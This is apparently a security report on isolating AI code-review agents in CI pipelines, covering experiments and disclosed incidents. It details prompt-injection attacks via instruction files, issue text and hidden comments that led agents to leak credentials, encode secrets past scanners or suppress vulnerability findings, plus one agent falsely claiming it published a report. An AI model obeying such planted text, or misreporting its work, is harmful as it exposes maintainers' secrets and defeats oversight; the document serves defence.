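GitHub (2023) added just-in-time runners, which an orchestrator creates through GitHub's API and which run at most one job. They don't need the usual registration token, which reduces the exposure of long-lived credentials. But *Secure use* cautions that reusing the hardware can still expose information from the previous job. Charmhub's *github-runner docs* describe a package that manages self-hosted runners and avoids this problem by giving each one its own single-use virtual machine. The package also enforces repository settings meant to ensure that a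 trusted person reviews code before it runs, which would prevent the library from reviewing strangers' pull requests automatically.

### The isolation rules in SLSA

SLSA, or Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a community framework for judging how far people can trust a software build. Its third and highest build level requires the platform to run each build in a new, short-lived environment. A build must not be able to affect a later build or one running at the same time, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses.

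These rules apply even between builds of the same project. Every pull request the library reviews belongs to one project, so a platform that separated only its customers from each other would still let a stranger's pull request contaminate a maintainer's.

SLSA also requires a build's output to be identical whether or not it uses a cache. The library can test this for its dependencies by occasionally building them from scratch and comparing hashes, provided the builds are reproducible. It can't test the reviews this way, because a model may write a different review each time.

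The framework covers builds and wasn't written for agents. It also doesn't prohibit a build from sending work to a self-hosted runner outside the platform's protection. A project could therefore use a platform that meets the third level and still run its agent on a machine that nobody wipes.

### A container for each session in claude.ai

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The file system lasts for one session, and the container has no access to the user's own files. Anthropic says this leaves little for an attack to damage but also limits what Claude can do, because there is no persistent workspace.

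A session can include several attempts. A user might ask Claude to process a hostile file and later, in the same session, a confidential one. Anything the first file caused Claude to write could presumably still be there when Claude processes the second. That may be acceptable when one person chose both files, but the library receives each pull request from a different stranger.

Anthropic similarly gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for that session, which it can revoke without affecting the user's own login. The library could do the same for the model proxy, so that a token copied from one attempt would not work in the next.

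### What teardown costs

The most visible drawback is start-up time. If a new workspace takes 30 seconds to start, 10,000 reviews add about 83 hours of machine time. Those hours are cheap compared with the same amount of a maintainer's time, and each contributor waits only half a minute longer.

Tan and colleagues report that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it starts faster and uses fewer resources than small virtual machines. In 74,379 paired runs, 86.91% of tasks passed in gVisor after Tencent's fixes, compared with 86.78% in ordinary containers. The comparison measures correctness and includes no start-up times, and it appears on gVisor's own website. Even so, Tencent's scale is good evidence that a library with a few dozen pull requests a day can run its attempts in separate sandboxes.

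Building the service may be harder than running it. According to SLSA's *Build env track basics*, platforms usually need significant changes to maintain short-lived build environments. Many rely on a public cloud provider for the machines, so the provider's systems must also be secure. A hosted runner is probably the better choice for a small project.

Starting from nothing also means downloading and rebuilding dependencies each time. The library can avoid this with a cache that a trusted job on the base branch fills and each review attempt can only read. The agent's own downloads and build results go into the temporary layer and are deleted with it. GitHub's restriction on cache writes from untrusted triggers follows the same pattern. Maintainers can also put the dependencies in the fixed image. GitHub supports custom images, but only on its larger runners, which require a paid plan.

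As with the setup snapshot, the trusted job must never build a stranger's code, or the contamination would pass into the cache.

Teardown also destroys evidence. If a maintainer discovers a week later that a token was stolen, the machine that leaked it no longer exists. GitHub advises operators to forward logs from ephemeral runners to external storage before using the runners in production. GitHub's Agentic Workflows log network traffic, exchanges with the model, tool use and sensitive actions on the machine, according to InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*.

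Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send out data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request. It also says that the event logs administrators can retrieve from Cowork are no substitute for live monitoring. Investigators therefore need the input as well as the logs. If the library keeps the pre-step's manifest, the contributor's files and the hash of the image, investigators can rebuild the workspace as it was at the start. The model's output may differ on a second run, so the library should also save the original transcript.

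After stopping a suspicious attempt's processes and before deleting its disk, the orchestrator can copy the workspace to storage that no other attempt can read. The copy still contains the attack, so the library's maintainers should keep it away from any agent that has credentials. In a Slack thread about the malicious prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

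### Agents that are meant to remember

Some agents are useful because they remember what they have learned. A reviewing agent might note that the library supports an old version of a programming language, or that a certain test often fails for no reason. Destroying the whole workspace would erase these notes, and the agent would repeat the same mistakes. But keeping notes also preserves false ones, such as "changes to the login code need no review", and researchers have experimentally planted false memories in agents.

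Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It says an increasing share of an agent's context persists between sessions, including product memory, `CLAUDE.md` files, mounted workspaces and the state folders of long-running agents. If an attacker plants an instruction in any of these, the agent loads it again each time it starts. Cowork, for example, mounts the user's chosen folder and the `.claude` folder in its virtual machine, so discarding the machine would leave both in place.

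Anthropic thinks more systems will need classifiers that scan for such attacks at start-up. These classifiers may help, but they can miss a false note that looks like an ordinary fact about the project, and that note can then mislead the agent in any later run.

The library can avoid most of the conflict by treating memory like the read-only cache. When an attempt involves a stranger's work, the agent can read the notes but not change them. If it learns something useful, it proposes a note in its output, and a maintainer decides whether to add it. Cowork already offers read-only access as an option for mounted folders. The agent would learn only as fast as maintainers approve notes, though, and they may stop reading the proposals carefully. Short notes in a fixed format would be easier to review.

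If the agent has to write its own notes, keeping a separate memory for each contributor limits the spread of contamination. Suppose 20 contributors each send five pull requests. With the same 1% chance of contamination, about 3 of the 100 runs would be contaminated on average, compared with 37 for a shared memory. With separate memories, a hostile contributor can affect only reviews of their own work. However, the agent no longer carries lessons from one contributor to the next, and those are often the most useful.

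Each note should also record which attempt wrote it and which earlier notes that attempt had read. If the maintainers later discover that a pull request was hostile, they can delete the notes from the attempt that processed it and any later notes that may derive from them. Deleting only the first set isn't enough, because the agent may have repeated a false claim in its own words in later notes.

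## What controlled experiments show

The 1% contamination rate in the arithmetic above is an assumption, as are most of the other attack rates so far. Researchers have measured some rates by attacking agents under controlled conditions. Their experiments give good evidence for preparing the input before the agent starts and some evidence about containment, but very little about launch gates or teardown.

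### Attacks on real GitHub workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that attacks agents inside real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a new public repository, adds the workflow and its secrets, plants the attack, and opens a pull request or an issue. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

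The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks didn't apply to every workflow, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. In 15 of them, the attack worked on at least one model. Each provider's agents were vulnerable to at least one attack that the team rated high severity.

For most attacks, GitInject judged success by looking for evidence in the repository, such as a stolen token in a comment, so a hijacked agent couldn't get a favourable verdict just by what it said. A reviewer that misses a bug leaves no such evidence, so in those cases a second language model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

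Not all the results apply directly to the library. The team ran Google's workflow under `pull_request_target` but tested the Claude and Codex reviewers under the more restrictive `pull_request`. A stranger could therefore use the attacks on those two reviewers only if the maintainers had changed the trigger or supplied the key in some other way.

### The same instruction in two places

The team tested two instructions to the agent, one to reveal a credential and the other to overlook a vulnerability. They put each instruction in a pull request's description and in an instruction file, keeping the model and workflow the same, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of its location.

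Seven of the nine models followed both instructions when they came from a file. In ten of the resulting 14 comparisons, the model ignored the same instruction in the description, and in the other four it followed the instruction in both places. Because this count includes only models that followed the instructions in the file, it could not include a case where an instruction worked only in the description. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instructions in both places. With them included, the instruction worked only in the file in ten of 18 comparisons.

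Those two were the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both files, so the maintainers can't assume that a newer model will ignore a planted file.

The clearest case involved Google's model key, which a command can recover from Gemini CLI's parent process. All three Gemini models refused in all five runs when the description asked for this, but complied every time when the request came from `GEMINI.md`.

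A subtler attack targeted the reviewer's judgment. The pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in a way that leaked information through timing. According to an instruction file, a separate team reviewed such comparisons, so the agent should leave them alone. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude followed the restriction and didn't report the flaw.

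The team also ran two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. When placed in the instruction file, each attack succeeded in all five runs on each of the three platforms. When placed in the description, the attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and suppressed the finding in one. The team suspects that the Hugging Face agent gave the description as much authority as the instruction file, but didn't test this. The team wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows itself, so the results don't measure those companies' own review products.

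### Which defences worked, and what they cost

The team then tested defences against nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues. Four steal credentials, four make the reviewer miss a flaw, and one runs up the owner's bill. The team also gave each defended workflow five harmless review tasks to see what normal work the defence disrupted.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed | Related design choice |
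|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Checkout doesn't save the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Trusted pre-step |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Safeguard for the launch gate to check |
| Markdown files removed, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Trusted pre-step |
| The three defences above combined | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Pre-step and a safeguard |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Launch rule based on the author |
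| The three combined, plus the author rule | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Pre-step, safeguard and launch rule |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Human approval of merges |

In the pre-step, not saving the token stopped three thefts without harming the legitimate tasks, and removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. The size of the second effect depends on which attacks were tested. If most of the nine attacks had used descriptions, restricting the tools might have looked more effective than removing files.

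Removing Markdown files also covers only the files the team tested. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another file type, and the Claude component supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The team didn't test whether either allows injection. Starting the agent in a copy of the base branch, as the pre-step described earlier does, should keep out a contributor's version of any of these files.

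Restricting the tools stopped all four credential thefts, because each needed a shell command. It stopped none of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment, which only require the reviewer to be able to read and write. Three of those attacks relied on instruction files, so removing the files stopped them. The fourth used the description and succeeded even with all three defences in place.

The attack that runs up the owner's bill also still worked. The attacker fills the description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, a run cost the owner $1.11 if the agent complied and $0.32 if it refused. A smaller size limit in the pre-step, which Isbarov and colleagues suggest but didn't test, would reduce the cost of each attempt.

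The author rule stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outside the trusted list. That result means little for the library, because the rule would reject every pull request from outside that list. The result also doesn't test a launch gate, since the rule checks only who wrote the pull request.

Limiting the agent to giving advice stopped it from merging a malicious change by itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original goals.

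### What five runs can show

The team ran each attack five times per model. On GitHub, every combination of attack and model gave either five successes or none. The team calculated that five failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%.

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing in all five test runs and about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Five failed runs are therefore weak evidence that the library is safe.

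The results are more informative when pooled. The team reports 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model. In 31 of them, the attack failed in every run, for a total of 155 runs without a success. If each of those 31 combinations had a 2% success rate, there would have been about a 96% chance of at least one success, so their average rate is probably below 2%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and the result applies only to the wording the team used.

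Rewording the instructions made no difference in a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model wrote ten versions of each of two instructions for both locations, an instruction file and a description. All 20 versions in an instruction file succeeded, and all 20 in a description failed. An attacker who learned from each failure might still do better, since these versions were written in advance and each ran only once.

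### Why simulated tests missed real attacks

Most research on prompt injection uses simulated tools. When the agent issues a command, a test program returns a made-up result instead of running the command on a real computer. This is cheaper and safer, but the findings depend on what the simulator includes.

Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with results from three simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which had succeeded on GitHub.

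| Benchmark | Real successes missed | False alarms among 55 real failures | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The two benchmarks with the higher agreement, 79.7%, detected none of the 14 successful attacks. A program that always answered "safe" would get the same score, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

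Most misses happen because the simulated shell lacks the token that `actions/checkout` saves on a real runner. When an agent follows the planted instruction in the simulation, it finds no token, so the benchmark records a failed attack. False alarms happen when the simulator allows something that the real sandbox would block, such as an upload to an outside server.

The team chose the attacks partly to expose this difference, so the 71% and 100% figures aren't general error rates for these benchmarks. Six of the ten underlying attacks needed something that exists only on a real runner. The 14 successes also share a few attacks and models, so they count as fewer than 14 independent tests.

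A live test can mislead if it runs from the wrong account. In one attack, a failing test's error message contained an instruction for an agent to move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account. The workflow never ran from a stranger's fork, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow needs to start. The maintainers should therefore test their pipeline from an account with no rights in the project.

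### A guard that failed closed

GitInject tested working defences, but in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), part of a defence broke during the experiment, which gives a rare look at failing closed in practice.

The study used a coding agent that sometimes had to send a status report to an approved server. The project's files contained hidden instructions to misbehave, for example by adding a secret to the report. A guard inspected each action the agent proposed, and a sandbox restricted its access to files and the network. In some configurations, a mediator outside the sandbox, similar to the broker described earlier, sent requests the guard had approved. The researchers measured what reached their test servers and which files changed, without relying on the defences' own logs.

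In a 300-run experiment, attacks did harm in 12 of 36 runs without a sandbox, guard or mediator, and in none of 36 with the sandbox alone. But the sandbox also stopped every honest task that needed the network, so only 12 of 24 honest runs succeeded. With the guard and mediator added, all 24 honest runs succeeded, but four attacks got through. A rule that blocked any request containing a complete line from a secret file reduced that to two, both of which sent the secret's value without the rest of its line.

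A separate 80-run experiment used OpenShell as the sandbox and replaced the home-made guard with SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a language model that judges doubtful cases.

| Protection | Attacks that did harm | Valid attack runs | Honest runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Guard | 4 | 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Guard and sandbox | 0 | 9 | 2 of 4 |
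| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 7 | 4 of 4 |

Only 68 of the 80 runs produced valid results. In the other 12, the judge failed to return a readable verdict, so the guard blocked the action, as the researchers had configured it to do. They didn't count these runs as safe, because an error had caused the block. If all 12 invalid runs had been harmful, the guard alone would have allowed harm in eight of 12 attack runs.

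When the researchers replayed the judge's inputs, the same twelve failed because the judge used all 256 tokens (pieces of text) it was allowed before finishing its answer. With 2,048 tokens, it reached a verdict every time and blocked all of them. The original blocks therefore matched the working judge's decisions in the replay, but the guard's record of blocked actions would not have shown that the judge failed on twelve of its 18 calls. Operators of fail-closed pipelines should record the reason for each refusal so that they can tell when a safeguard is broken.

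All twelve errors occurred in attack runs, so the experiment says nothing about how much honest work this guard would wrongly refuse.

The scanner apparently didn't stop an action when a check returned "unknown", because an action with no findings didn't go to the judge. It ran 131 checks on each of 228 actions, and about 12% of the results were unknown, an average of 16 per action. Treating every unknown as a refusal would probably have halted the agent. Failing closed is therefore practical for a few checks that should always give an answer, like those in the launch gate, but not for a long list of checks that often can't.

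In two runs, the mediator delivered the encoded secret file to the approved server. The guard had detected nothing to send to the judge, so the judge's errors did not contribute. The sandbox alone would have stopped both deliveries, but it also stopped the honest upload in both of its runs. In the Cowork theft, an unapproved payload also went to an approved destination.

Singh and Srinivasa then made the mediator check the message itself and accept only four exact texts. It rejected both attacks, but it also rejected both honest reports because the agent had written the characters for a line break instead of a real one. A version that tolerated this difference rejected both attacks and delivered both honest reports. If the library requires reviews in a strict format, it should expect similar false rejections and test the format on honest reviews first.

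After each of the strict version's four rejections, the agent claimed that it had published the report. An orchestrator should therefore rely on the mediator's record of what was sent, never on the agent's account.

These experiments ran each task twice in each configuration, using one small local model. They show ways that combined defences can fail, but can't establish how often this happens.

### Attacks that wait for a later session

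An earlier pull request could endanger the library's reviewer only if hostile content entered persistent state, remained there until the next review, and then changed what the agent did. Several experiments measure these steps.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested all three with OpenClaw, an agent that saves notes to files and loads them in later sessions. During an ordinary task, the agent read an email, chat message, forum post or sales listing containing a false but plausible fact or rule. The user then gave it a harmless task in a new session, which had the saved files but no conversation history. The attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four models. In one scenario, the agent secretly copied the attacker on the user's emails.

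A pipeline that clears only the conversation between tasks would therefore remain exposed.

An attack can also look harmless in the session where it enters. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid instructions in documents that users gave to OpenClaw and Claude Code. With the model Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in the same session in only 6.4% of trials but in a later session in 70%, so a single-session test would have missed most of the leaks. Across three models, Claude Code saved the attacker's rule to memory in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw did so in 73.7%. A warning in the prompt often kept the rule out of memory but gave little protection once the rule was saved.

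Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, had difficulty making Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files with outside content. This result seems to conflict with the high rates above, but they tried it only in an initial exploration, with different models and a different kind of memory. Their main experiments began with the hostile text already in a file and examined what happened next.

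Claude Opus 4.7 refused to add code that would expose a private key, but in all ten trials it left in place the planted rule requesting that code. It often flagged another planted rule as an attack and offered to delete it if the user agreed. In an unattended pipeline, nobody would answer that offer, and a weaker model might later load the same rule. The two Codex models usually deleted the key-stealing rule themselves. GPT-5.2 failed to recognize a different attack and copied its instruction to install a vulnerable package into `AGENTS.md`, a more trusted file.

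Ordinary project files can also carry an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the project file from the first session, which made the hostile code look like an established convention. With only ten trials, some of the rise could be chance. Deleting only the memory files would have left that project file on the disk.

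Stored skills, which are procedures an agent saves and reuses, may be riskier still. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared skills, memory and retained conversation in 1,896 simulated cases and found skills the most vulnerable overall. The team also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a real agent program, with working file, database and web operations, so the evidence for the attack does not come only from simulation.

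*Takedown* (2025) examined several coding agents and found that all of them kept their rule files inside the workspace, where a hostile project could supply its own. Two of the agents kept their memory outside the workspace. This protects the memory from files that arrive with a project, but an agent may still write a false note there itself.

### Clean memory and restricted memory

A smaller experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest to testing teardown. They added a harmless but unrequested writing rule to the agent's memory, then gave it 30 tasks. The agent followed the rule in 14 of them, compared with none of 30 when the memory was clean. It never followed the rule when the user's instruction overrode it, and followed it in four tasks when the memory also held a general policy against unrequested additions.

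The experiment shows how contaminated memory affects the next task, an effect that teardown is supposed to prevent. It doesn't show whether a real teardown would remove everything, because the researchers supplied the clean memory themselves instead of producing it through a cleanup that could fail.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) separates storing an attack from acting on it. Its agents could save hostile content during three sessions, and in some conditions the researchers removed the tool for recalling it in the fourth. However, a fault in the save function replaced the stored key with a placeholder in every condition, so the size of any reduction from removing the tool is uncertain.

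ZoneClaw offers an alternative for agents that need to keep their memory. It puts claims from outside sources in a low-trust area that the acting part of the agent can't read. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if existing trusted content supports it. In 480 trials, this reduced successful attacks from 372 to six, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. Two attacks adapted to the design failed in all 30 trials.

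The result supports the earlier suggestion that a maintainer should approve a reviewing agent's notes. In ZoneClaw, a language model makes the decision instead. The prototype separates the roles through prompts and tool permissions, but the operating system does not enforce the separation.

### The missing tests of launch gates and teardown

None of the main comparisons in these experiments isolates the effect of a launch gate or of destroying the workspace. GitInject used a new repository for every run, so it couldn't measure the effect of teardown. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review, lists session isolation as a defence against persistent attacks, but says current studies provide limited analysis of recovery after a compromise.

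Gore ran 23 tests on coding agents with and without a sandbox, tool restrictions and a skill scanner. The tests showed whether each protection worked at a basic level once installed. They did not cover memory poisoning. Comparing protected and unprotected agents also doesn't show whether a pipeline would detect a missing protection and refuse to start.

Part of the case for a launch gate needs no experiment, because an agent that never starts can't do harm. Isbarov and colleagues reason the same way about human approval. They didn't give it a success rate because withholding approval stops every attack they studied, while granting it restores the full risk. An experiment would have to measure how often a gate misses a broken safeguard, how often it refuses an honest run, and whether tired maintainers start to override it.

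The maintainers could measure the gate's miss rate without calling the model, since the gate runs first. They would break the sandbox on purpose in many different ways, run the gate each time, and count how often it approves the launch. If it refused all 300 independent trials, its miss rate for those kinds of faults would probably be below 1%, because a gate with a 1% miss rate would miss nothing in 300 trials only about 5% of the time. The test would not cover faults that nobody thought to include.

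A test of teardown needs a malicious pull request followed by a benign one from a different contributor. The orchestrator would keep the whole workspace between the two requests in one group of trials, keep only the agent's memory in another, and replace everything in a third. The malicious request could plant a harmless marker, and the researchers would count how often the marker appeared in the review of the benign one. To test the rule about failed teardowns, they could make some deletions fail and check whether the orchestrator refuses the next attempt.

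## What disclosed vulnerabilities and incidents show

Published cases help show whether companies run pipelines that are open to an attack and whether anyone has used it, while an experiment can show only that the attack works. Between December 2025 and July 2026, security researchers described three weaknesses in widely used agent pipelines, which they named PromptPwnd, Comment and Control, and GitLost. They demonstrated all three by attacking the agents themselves. The fourth case includes a real attack, in which someone used a publishing token belonging to Cline, the coding agent, to release a version in February 2026 that its maintainers had not approved.

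### The unauthorized Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change code. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) notes that the only secret directly exposed was the Anthropic key.

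The build cache made the flaw much more serious. The triage workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker couldn't overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker who controlled the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real entries, then save poisoned ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would later restore the poisoned packages and run them with access to the publishing tokens.

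According to Khan, a change at GitHub had made this much easier. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once every 24 hours. After that date it removed them immediately, so an attacker could finish in minutes, within a single run. Cline added its triage workflow a month later.

Cline's tokens for publishing test releases could also publish real ones. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so the test and real tokens had the same powers. npm, the JavaScript package registry, can limit a token to one package, but this didn't separate the two because Cline published test and real versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

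Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times without getting a substantive reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the npm token, which was still valid, to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

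Apart from the version number, the only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk, which understates the risk given its long list of security advisories. Whoever published the release could have installed something far worse the same way.

How the token got out is less certain. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He concludes that someone probably poisoned the cache, but says it is unclear whether they got in through the triage workflow, although that was the most obvious route. He had tested the injection only on a copy of Cline's repository, and he repeated in an update listed by the AI Incident Database that he had done no overt testing on the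 real one. The case is therefore strong evidence that an attacker obtained and used a publishing token, but weaker evidence that the attack began with a prompt injection.

Cline's triage job already ran on a machine that GitHub destroyed afterward, which Rizwan gives as one reason the source code stayed safe. But the cache persisted, so teardown would have blocked this attack route only if it had also removed everything the triage job could save there. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on cache writes from untrusted triggers targets the same weakness.

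Cline no longer uses the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a method in which GitHub vouches for each publishing run. When staff revoke a credential, they now have to test it instead of relying on a management page. The library's teardown includes the same test, which would have found Cline's surviving token eight days before the attacker used it.

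### Credentials on the same machine as the agent

PromptPwnd is Aikido's name for a pattern in which a workflow puts a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent that has powerful tools and credentials. Daelman demonstrated it on a workflow that used an agent to sort issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. The agent's environment held the model key, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token with write access to issues and pull requests.

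As a precaution, Google's workflow passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which keeps a shell from running them but doesn't prevent prompt injection. Google also limited the agent to four shell commands, which could print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Aikido planted text disguised as an addition to the project's instruction file, and the agent wrote its own keys into the body of the issue. Limiting the commands gave little protection here because one of them could publish text and the agent had access to the keys.

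Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The company says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but says it has confirmed an attack route in only some of the workflows it found. Aikido sells a scanner for this problem, so it has a reason to describe the pattern broadly. Some defaults help. For example, a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if its owner has changed two safety settings.

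Four months later, the researcher Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack that exploits the same arrangement in agents from three companies. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In his text, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), Guan stresses that the attacker needs no server, because GitHub carries both the planted text in and the stolen credentials out.

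The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and passed every environment variable to the agent's program. The agent collected the credentials and posted them in a comment as a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log, where a maintainer would be less likely to notice them. Google's Gemini component also posted its model key in a public comment.

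By default, GitHub withholds secrets from forks' pull requests. If the library's maintainers had built a reviewer like this one, a stranger's pull request would therefore expose their model key only if they had given such requests access to secrets, for instance through `pull_request_target`.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended, with three protections outside the model: a filter that removed credentials from the agent's shell, a scanner that looked for secrets in its commits, and a firewall. The attack succeeded with all three running. The filter cleaned only the shell's own environment, so the shell could still read credentials from other processes on the same machine. The scanner looked for the usual form of a GitHub token and missed tokens that the agent had encoded. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent has to push code there. The attack produced a pull request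 containing four encoded credentials, which anyone with access to the repository could decode.

Multiplying the three layers' failure rates as if they were independent would badly underestimate this risk. Each layer left a gap that the same attack could pass through, so an attacker who knew the route would succeed whenever the model complied.

The Copilot attack also needed a person to assign the issue to the agent. Guan had put his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub's normal view hides, so the person assigning the issue would have seen only an ordinary request. A maintainer who approves a run therefore needs to see the same text that the agent will read. The cleaning step in GitHub Agentic Workflows helps by making hidden comments visible.

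### Leaks through routes that the operator had approved

An agent can leak private data without stealing a credential. In GitLost, researchers at the security company Noma attacked a GitHub Agentic Workflow that answered issues. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

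Noma opened an issue in a public repository, written as a request from a sales executive. GitHub automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent followed instructions hidden in the issue, fetched the README files of one private and one public repository, and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this behaviour, but Noma got past them with a small change in wording.

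The product keeps credentials away from the agent and holds its comment until filters have checked it. Those protections could all have worked as designed without stopping the leak, because a README contains no key for a filter to recognize and a single comment is well within the output limits. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi describes the agent as a "credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker can't. The agent rarely needs access to other repositories to answer an issue in one.

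The way the run started may also matter. GitHub's pre-activation job checks the role of whoever triggered a run. Here the automation triggered the run by assigning an issue that a stranger had opened, so a check on the automation's role could pass even though a stranger wrote the text. SiliconANGLE doesn't report whether this happened, but the library can rule it out by having its orchestrator record who wrote the material as well as who started the run.

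The theft from Cowork also used an approved route. The agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers, and the sandbox allowed this, as designed, because those servers were on its allowlist. Someone outside the company reported the theft, and Anthropic mentions no victims.

The corrected proxy accepts only the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't have distinguished a hijacked Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy also blocks requests for Anthropic's servers to fetch something on the agent's behalf, which removes a second attack route.

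The library's review comment is an approved route of this kind, and it is safe only if the agent can't read anything worth stealing. A public library with no private repositories is well placed to meet that condition, but a company that runs the same service across its whole organization is not, unless it restricts each run to one repository.

### Protections that were missing when they were needed

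Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of the three flaws in Claude Code's start-up. In each case, Claude Code processed input from a folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic advises other designers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration, and accepting connections from the same machine like requests from the internet.

Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer, which works when a developer is at the keyboard. Nobody is there to answer in the library's pipeline, so the pre-step has to keep the contributor's settings out of the folder before the agent program starts.

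Attackers target this moment. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that hackers planted malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories, and that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of them. One group of researchers found that the malware would collect credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The malware may not have used any of the three flaws that Anthropic fixed. But the incident shows that a repository's owner is a poor guide to whether its files are safe to load, since many developers would trust a Microsoft repository.

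In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that some evaluations of their models had run without the isolation their operators assumed. A launch gate that tests the isolation, instead of only reading the settings, is meant to catch this kind of fault.

### Fixes, bounties and disputes over severity

The companies disagreed with researchers about how serious these flaws were, and were sometimes inconsistent themselves. Anthropic rated the flaw in its security reviewer critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It told him that the component is "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic paid the least despite its critical rating, so the size of a bounty is a poor guide to how dangerous a flaw is.

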